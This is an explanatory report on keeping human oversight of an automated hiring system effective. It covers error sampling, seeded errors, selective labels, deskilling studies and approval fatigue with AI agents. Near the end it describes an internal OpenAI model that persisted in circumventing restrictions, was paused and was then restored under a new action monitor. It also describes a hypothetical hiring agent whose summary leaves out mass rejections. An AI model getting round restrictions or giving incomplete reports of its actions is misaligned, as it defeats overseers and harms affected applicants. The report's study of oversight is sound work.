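Experts have to read a random sample of real applications, without seeing the score or the recruiter's decision, because seeded errors can't show how many mistakes the system makes or whom they affect. How many applications they need to read depends on what the company wants to know.

If it only wants to know whether errors occur, a small sample will do. When a share $p$ of results is wrong, the number of random cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error is

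$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

At an error rate of 3%, this gives 99. But a sample of 99 provides only a rough estimate of how common errors are. If experts found three errors in it, the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 9%. The sample would also contain only about 10 applicants from the ethnic group, and would have a 30% chance of including none of the group's wrong rejections.

Comparing the groups takes a larger sample, drawn separately from each. To detect a difference between error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the company needs roughly this many cases per group:

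$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting the difference if it exists, at 80%. For rates of 12% and 2%, the required sample is about 100 applications from each group. At six minutes each, reading all 200 takes 20 hours and costs $800.

Smaller differences are much harder to detect. To tell 6% from 3%, the company would need about 750 applications from each group, which is three-quarters of the ethnic group's applicants for the month. Finding no clear difference between two samples of 100 is therefore weak evidence that the system treats the groups equally.

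The company also has to adjust for how it drew the sample. Experts who read 100 applications from each group would find about 14 errors, or 7% of the sample. That is higher than the overall error rate of 3% because the ethnic group makes up half of the sample but only a tenth of the applicants.

The same sample can show whether the seeded errors are realistic. With 200 applications a month, experts would find about 42 real errors in a quarter. If recruiters catch real errors at the same 20% rate as seeded ones, they should have caught about eight of the 42. If they caught only one or two, the seeded errors are probably too easy to spot.

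A company probably still needs this sampling when a manager approves every decision, because the approval may be a formality. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, drawing on its experience with employers, describes a process in which the system sorted candidates by colour. The manager considered the successful candidates properly but rubber-stamped the rejection of those marked red. A sample that mixed all the decisions could have made this manager look fairly careful, so the company should report the results for rejections separately.

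### What nobody learns about rejected applicants

Even expert reviewers can't tell the company how rejected applicants would have done the job, because it sees job performance only for the people it hires. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the system's own decisions determine which outcomes (the "labels") anyone sees. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that it affects any attempt to evaluate a new decision system with data collected under the old one. Bail decisions have the same problem, since judges can see whether defendants reoffend on release only for those they release.

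Checking only accepted people can make a bad system seem perfect. In the running example, this check would find no errors in either group, because everyone the system recommends is qualified. The problem can get worse if the vendor retrains the system only on accepted applicants. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a simple case in which every accepted person turns out well, and retraining on those people pushes the model to the most extreme setting available.

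*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that an organisation can compare groups' acceptance rates directly, because it knows whom it accepted. Error rates are harder to compare, since they depend on outcomes that nobody observed. The organisation could use a model to predict the missing outcomes, but the predictions contain mistakes and can amplify existing bias.

Blind review by experts is a partial answer, and it works better with two experts than with one. Suppose an expert misjudges 5% of applications. If she read all 4,150 rejections, she would call about 480 of them wrong, when the true number is 300. Her count would be too high because most of the rejected applicants were unqualified, so she would mistake more of them for qualified applicants than she would overlook qualified ones. If a second expert independently made mistakes at the same rate, and the company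 counted only the applicants both experts thought were qualified, the figure would be about 280.

However, experts' mistakes are rarely independent. Two recruiters who both distrust career breaks will agree with each other, and with a system that learned from people like them. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) used experts' agreement to supplement missing outcomes in simulations based on child-welfare screening. The method did better than the alternatives in every case except the one the paper identifies as the method's failure mode. The company could choose experts with different backgrounds, but they may still share a prejudice.

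The company could also interview a few randomly chosen rejected applicants. If it invited 40 a month, it would interview 480 in a year and find about 35 who were qualified. It could then estimate that about 5% to 10% of rejections were wrong, or roughly 220 to 410 people a month. At two hours per interview, this would cost $3,200 a month. The interviewers shouldn't know whom the company picked at random, and the applicants must have a real chance of getting the job.

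Random selection is easier to defend in recruitment than in many other fields. An applicant who gets an unexpected interview loses an afternoon at most and may gain a job, whereas releasing defendants at random could put other people in danger. Random selection still doesn't fully solve the problem, because an interview is only another prediction of how well the applicant would do the job.

A company can also learn more by choosing some applicants because it is unsure about them. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) tested an "exploring" algorithm, which gives extra weight to applicants whose potential is uncertain, such as those with backgrounds the company has rarely considered. They used nearly 90,000 applications to a large American company, which had rejected about 95% at the first screening, according to MIT Sloan. A conventional algorithm selected people who were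 more likely to be hired than those the company had chosen, but picked far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. The exploring algorithm improved both hiring rates and diversity.

This result is promising, but the researchers faced the same problem they were trying to solve, because they used past records and had to estimate what would have happened when an algorithm picked someone the company had never interviewed. They measured whether applicants got offers and jobs, but not how well the people hired did their work.

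### A one-page report for leaders

The board's current report has two figures, showing that 97% of results were correct and 1% were overruled. A better report would still fit on one page. The ICO expects UK employers that automate recruitment to review bias monthly, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. The head of recruitment could see monthly figures, and the board could see three months combined, which gives narrower ranges.

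The table shows hypothetical results for one quarter, with 300 blind expert reviews per group and 150 seeded errors, 60 of them involving the ethnic group. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals, except in the fourth row, where they are rough estimates.

| Figure | The ethnic group | Everyone else | Act if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the system | 45% | 60% | The lower rate is less than four-fifths of the higher |
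| Qualified but rejected by the system, as a share of applicants | 12% (9% to 16%) | 2% (1% to 4%) | The ranges don't overlap |
| Seeded errors caught by recruiters | 15% (8% to 26%) | 23% (16% to 33%) | Either rate is below 67% |
| Qualified people still rejected after review, per month | 102 (70 to 140) | 138 (60 to 300) | The total is above 100 |
| Overrides that fixed an error, and that spoiled a correct result | 54 and 12 | 126 and 108 | Recruiters spoil more than they fix |

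The page should also say how many recruiters have no test results and why, so that the company doesn't repeat TSA's mistake.

The 67% comes from a decision that only the leaders can make, namely how many qualified people they are prepared to reject by mistake. If they will tolerate $T$ a month and the system makes $E$ errors, recruiters have to catch at least

$$1 - \frac{T}{E}$$

of them. With a limit of 100 and 300 errors, that is two-thirds. If recruiters can't catch more than 60% even with plenty of time, the system has to make no more than 250 errors a month. Leaders should set the limit before they see the results, since it is tempting to choose one that the company already meets.

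Each trigger also needs a named person and a deadline, and the response should depend on how certain the figure is. If the whole range is on the wrong side of the limit, as it is here for seeded errors, the company should act at once, for example by having a second person read every rejection. If the range includes the limit, it makes sense to run more tests first, and to add some checks in the meantime if the possible harm is serious.

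The ranges also stop leaders from reading too much into small differences. Recruiters caught 15% of the seeded errors that affected the ethnic group and 23% of the others, but with so few tests, this difference could easily be due to chance. The difference in the system's own error rates is much too large to be due to chance.

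## Keeping the authority and the skill to overrule or stop a system

In the sample report for leaders, recruiters caught far too few of the seeded errors. That finding will lead to change only if someone has the right to suspend the system and the company can handle applications without it.

### From a bad result to a decision

The scoring system needs one named owner, in this case probably the head of recruitment, and a deputy for when she is away. If the company makes recruitment and IT jointly responsible, each department can wait for the other to act. The owner should be able to suspend the system first and explain afterwards. If she needs permission from the executive who bought it, she is asking him to admit a mistake, and the system keeps rejecting applicants while he decides.

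People with the authority to stop a system may still choose not to. In 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a pipe there had caused trouble for weeks, but the managers chose not to shut the reactor down. The accident began when workers trying to clear the pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water.

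For the hiring company, how disruptive it is to stop the system depends on the fallback, meaning how the company would handle applications without the system. Reading every application properly takes 1,000 hours a month. If recruiters can spare only 500 hours, 5,000 applicants a month join a queue, and the head of recruitment will soon be under pressure to switch the system back on. Suspending only the rejections would take much less time. Recruiters would accept the system's recommendations for interview and read only the applications it rejects, which takes about 208 hours at three minutes each. The company could also return to an earlier version of the system, if the vendor's contract allows it. It should test its fallback for a day or two each year, because a procedure that nobody has used since the purchase may no longer work.

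The owner also needs thresholds for acting, agreed before anyone sees the results, and these shouldn't require proof. Suppose the weekly figures suggest that a new version is wrongly rejecting 28 more people a week. Reading a week's rejections costs about $1,900. If the suspicion is right and recruiters catch 60% of the errors, they rescue about 17 people. If each of them is worth $1,000 to the company, the reading pays for itself whenever the chance that the suspicion is right is above

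$$\frac{1{,}900}{17{,}000} \approx 11\%$$

A manager who waits until she is 95% sure therefore waits much too long. But a company that compares many groups every month will get frequent false alarms, and it can't switch the system off each time. A sensible rule would have people read the rejections on reasonable suspicion, and suspend the system once a larger sample confirms a serious fault.

Recruiters may notice a fault before it appears in the figures, so the company has to make it safe for them to report one. Elish cites descriptions of managers at Three Mile Island treating regulations as empty bureaucratic hoops, and suggests that this climate may have kept worried operators from speaking up. A recruiter should be able to take her concern to someone outside her department and get a written answer by a fixed date, without the time counting against her quota. A direct route also loses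 fewer warnings. In the earlier four-step example, sending the concern straight to a board committee would raise its chance of arriving from 24% to 70%.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a person in this position absorbs blame that would otherwise damage the system's reputation.

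The operators at Three Mile Island did make a serious mistake when they shut off pumps supplying the reactor with emergency cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but still concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish chose her cases to explain the concept, so they don't show how often people get blamed unfairly.

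The person nearest to the system can also share the fault with the organisation. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for failing to deal with automation complacency among its drivers. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

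The hiring company's log shows which recruiter accepted each rejection. If an applicant sues, it will identify a recruiter who didn't choose the system, didn't set her own quota and never saw the error rates by group. The company can avoid this by matching each person's responsibility to what that person can change.

| Who | Answers for | Needs the authority to |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Her judgment on applications she had time to read | Overrule any result, and refuse to approve a batch she hasn't read |
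| Head of recruitment | Workloads, the review procedure and the response to test results | Suspend the system, lower quotas and pay for the fallback |
| Leaders | The purchase, and the number of errors they tolerate | Cancel the contract and commission independent tests |

If the company won't give a recruiter the authority in the last column, it should move the responsibility to someone who has it, because the recruiter can't prevent the harm without it. Authority doesn't guarantee effort, though. In Athey and colleagues' model, the worker tries less hard as the system improves, even when she has the final say.

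Companies often respond to AI errors by requiring approval from someone more senior. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* says that Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. The senior engineers' experience helps if they have time to read the changes and can reject them without being punished for delays, but otherwise requiring their approval mainly settles in advance who will be blamed.

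### Whether people lose the skill

A person with the authority to overrule a system also needs the skill to recognise when it is wrong, and Bainbridge warned that people lose skills they seldom use. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

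In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI and compared the three months before the introduction with the three months after it. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while the doctors were getting used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

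| Period | AI during the examination | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Whether the AI caused the fall is much less certain, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used it, and the patients also changed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. If the additional patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even with no change in how the doctors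 worked.

The last row of the table fits this explanation. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, though this difference could be due to chance. A change in the patients would lower both of the later figures, but a loss of skill could too, so the table isn't enough to decide between them.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, which left the result almost unchanged. But they grouped ages only as under 60 or 60 and over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, and the researchers acknowledge that an unusually high rate tends to drop back by itself. Examinations by the five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the missing detections, and the fall among the 14 men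 could be due to chance.

Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, they still had the skill but weren't fully using it, and retraining might do little to help. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

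Other studies have not found the same decline. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and found no significant change in how often they detected polyps of at least five millimetres without AI help, according to Life.hu's *A technológia árnyoldala* (2026). The trial could have missed a decline in detecting smaller polyps.

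*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the results of a Japanese study that followed 53 doctors for three years. When they worked without AI, those who had started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others didn't change significantly. However, a letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without the AI as with it. The letter suggests that the AI may direct doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The study didn't randomise patients, so those examined with the AI may have differed from those examined without it in ways the researchers couldn't see.

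Fear of losing skills is more widespread than evidence that it happens. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills. Sánchez found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

### Unaided practice, rotation and junior staff

The hiring company can measure its own recruiters' unaided skill without waiting for medical researchers. Experts already read 200 applications a month without seeing the scores. Each of the 20 recruiters could judge 20 of the same applications, also without scores, which would take 40 hours in total and cost $1,600 a month. The company would need about 680 judgments from each period it compares, or just under two months' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%.

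In their response to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly recommend that hospitals audit doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and schedule periods with the AI off. They don't think doing less of a task is always harmful. A doctor who no longer has to watch every frame for polyps may pay more attention to whether she has examined the whole bowel. They consider this shift unsafe only if nobody keeps the skills needed when the AI fails.

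Some skills may stop mattering. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Technology now lets surgeons treat many of those complications without opening it. A company could decide which skills to keep by considering what its staff would do without the system. As long as recruiters would go back to reading applications, they need to be able to judge one without a score.

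There is little evidence that unaided practice preserves skill. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later examinations without AI, so if the AI did cause the decline, that much unaided work didn't prevent it. Practice with feedback on mistakes might work better. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand occasionally, according to The Straits Times, and Budzyń and his co-authors cite research finding that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. This research is a good reason to practise, but it doesn't show how much practice is enough.

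The same evidence is missing for rotation. A company could move recruiters between scored and unscored applications, which would at least break up long sessions of approving results. It should keep recruiters within the field they know so that they can still recognise errors.

Junior staff may never acquire the skill. If the system handles the routine applications and people see only the doubtful ones, a new recruiter doesn't learn what an ordinary good application looks like. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, two doctors who also responded to the Polish study, want trainees to have regular sessions without AI and structured tests of competence. Budzyń and his co-authors replied that evidence about trainees is scarce, and their own study included no trainees.

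Juniors may also be poor judges of their own progress. Life.hu describes an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made 111 beginning medical students less accurate, and the students' confidence wasn't a reliable sign of whether they were right. As a reasonable but unproven precaution, the hiring company could have new recruiters work without scores for the first few months, then show them scores only after they pass a test on applications with known answers.

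### When the system is an agent

Suppose the vendor replaces the scoring system with an AI agent that reads applications, writes to applicants, books interviews and updates the company's records. If the agent asks for approval four times per application, recruiters receive 40,000 requests a month. Answering each in 20 seconds would take 222 hours a month, and 20 seconds isn't long enough to read an application.

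Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call the result approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) also warns that frequent or rushed requests can make review worse. Mitchell and colleagues think training could aggravate the problem through a feedback loop, though they don't claim to have observed one. If tired users approve confident plans that are easy to skim, and a developer treats those approvals as a sign of success, the agent will learn to produce more such plans.

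*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people can't approve every action in a long task. It recommends deciding which actions need approval by how risky, reversible and sensitive they are, and relaxing the requirements as an agent shows that it is reliable. Showing this takes a lot of evidence. If an agent performs 1,000 actions without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 120 in 40,000 actions.

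People who approve fewer of an agent's actions will depend more on its summaries. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a summary can leave out the decisive step. For example, the hiring agent might truthfully report that it has filled all 12 interview slots for a nursing job, but not mention that it also sent a rejection to everyone whose licence it couldn't find. If the agent then checks its own work, it may look for the licences in the same wrong place and conclude that the rejections were correct.

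Some of these steps are hard to undo. The company can apologise for a mistaken rejection, but by then the applicant may have taken another job. Shi and DiFranzo argue that approval has to come before the first consequential change, and that actions that are harder to repair need more independent review beforehand. The company could apply this to the hiring agent.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Check |
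|---|---|---|
| Draft a shortlist | Yes | People review a sample |
| Book an interview | Mostly, with an apology | One approval for each day's bookings |
| Send a rejection | Not fully | A recruiter reads the application first, and the letter waits three days |
| Delete an applicant's records | No | Two people approve, one from outside recruitment |

The three-day wait makes a rejection easier to reverse, because a second person can check a sample of the letters before they go out. Recruiters would also receive about 4,150 requests to approve rejections and a few dozen others, instead of 40,000.

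Shi and DiFranzo propose that an organisation should be able to answer seven questions about any consequential action:

- Who authorised it, and within what limits?
- Which step had the consequence?
- What evidence connects the request to the effect?
- Where could someone have stopped it?
- Who checked it, using what independent evidence?
- How can the organisation repair the effect?
- How can an affected person challenge it?

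The audit checked 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers, for this kind of information. Forty clearly described the tools an agent could use, and 37 the record it left. Only six clearly described a checkpoint before a consequential action, four described an independent check, two explained how to repair the effects, and one explained how to challenge them. A single person did the main coding, and the documents weren't a random sample. The audit shows how little outsiders can find out, but it can't establish how many agents lack a stop button because developers may have unpublished controls.

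### Which proposals have been through a test

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 measures for keeping reviewers alert and skilled. Their position paper reports no trials, but researchers have tested some of the measures elsewhere.

| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Reviewers record their own view first | Mixed: it helped people catch errors in the meal experiment but not in the heart-sound experiment |
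| Planted errors | Useful for measuring detection; in the laboratory they also improved it, mostly for the kind of target planted most often |
| Rewards for accuracy instead of speed | Students and online workers accepted fewer errors |
| Explicit approval before consequential steps, and review in batches | No trial of whether reviewers of agents catch more errors |
| Rotation, breaks and unaided practice | Little direct evidence |
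| Reviewers who don't benefit from approving | No direct trial, though airport officers did worse when outsiders ran the tests |
| Tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise | A new proposal, untested |

Mitchell and colleagues point out that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. The data can also mislead, because a recruiter who knows that her manager tracks reading time can leave each application open while she makes a phone call.

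Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions, often in the middle of a plan they haven't followed. This is a fair reason to expect adapting to agents to be harder. But their central claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", is stronger than the colonoscopy studies support, because those studies disagree about whether unaided performance falls at all.

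Nobody has tested in practice whether Shi and DiFranzo's seven questions prevent harm. Shi and DiFranzo suggest experiments that vary when an approval request appears and what it contains, and then measure how many errors people catch and how tired they get of answering. Such an experiment would take little extra work for a company that already plants errors.

### Pausing a model and bringing it back

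OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model sometimes persisted in getting around restrictions where earlier models would have given up. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this. The company paused its staff's access to the model in 2026 and later partly restored it.

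It then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions better over long tasks, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

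Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It then allowed limited internal use again and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The pause worked because someone was watching and few people were using the model, so OpenAI could stop without letting down customers. The evidence for restarting is weaker because it comes from the company itself, without figures, and the replayed cases were ones OpenAI already knew about when it designed the safeguards. "No serious circumvention" also covers only what OpenAI had noticed by July. Its earliest known record of the June breach of the Australian Medicare website dates from August, though it isn't clear that the same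 model was involved.

Leaving the final decision to the user is another weakness. Users want the task finished, so they have a reason to treat an alarm as false. Mitchell and colleagues want to separate the roles to avoid this conflict of interest. OpenAI says it made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. This should help reduce approval fatigue, as long as the company keeps checking that it isn't removing necessary interruptions too.

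The hiring company could restart its scoring system in a similar way after a suspension. It would first run the wrong rejections it knows about, perhaps 42 from the last quarter, through the vendor's corrected version. If the new version gets 40 of them right, the vendor may have fixed the fault or only adjusted the system to those 42 cases, so the company should also have experts read 100 new applications from each group, which is enough to detect a gap as large as the original one. If the results are good, the company could begin with one type of job and have a recruiter read every rejection for the first month. Someone other than the executive who bought the system should decide whether to go further.
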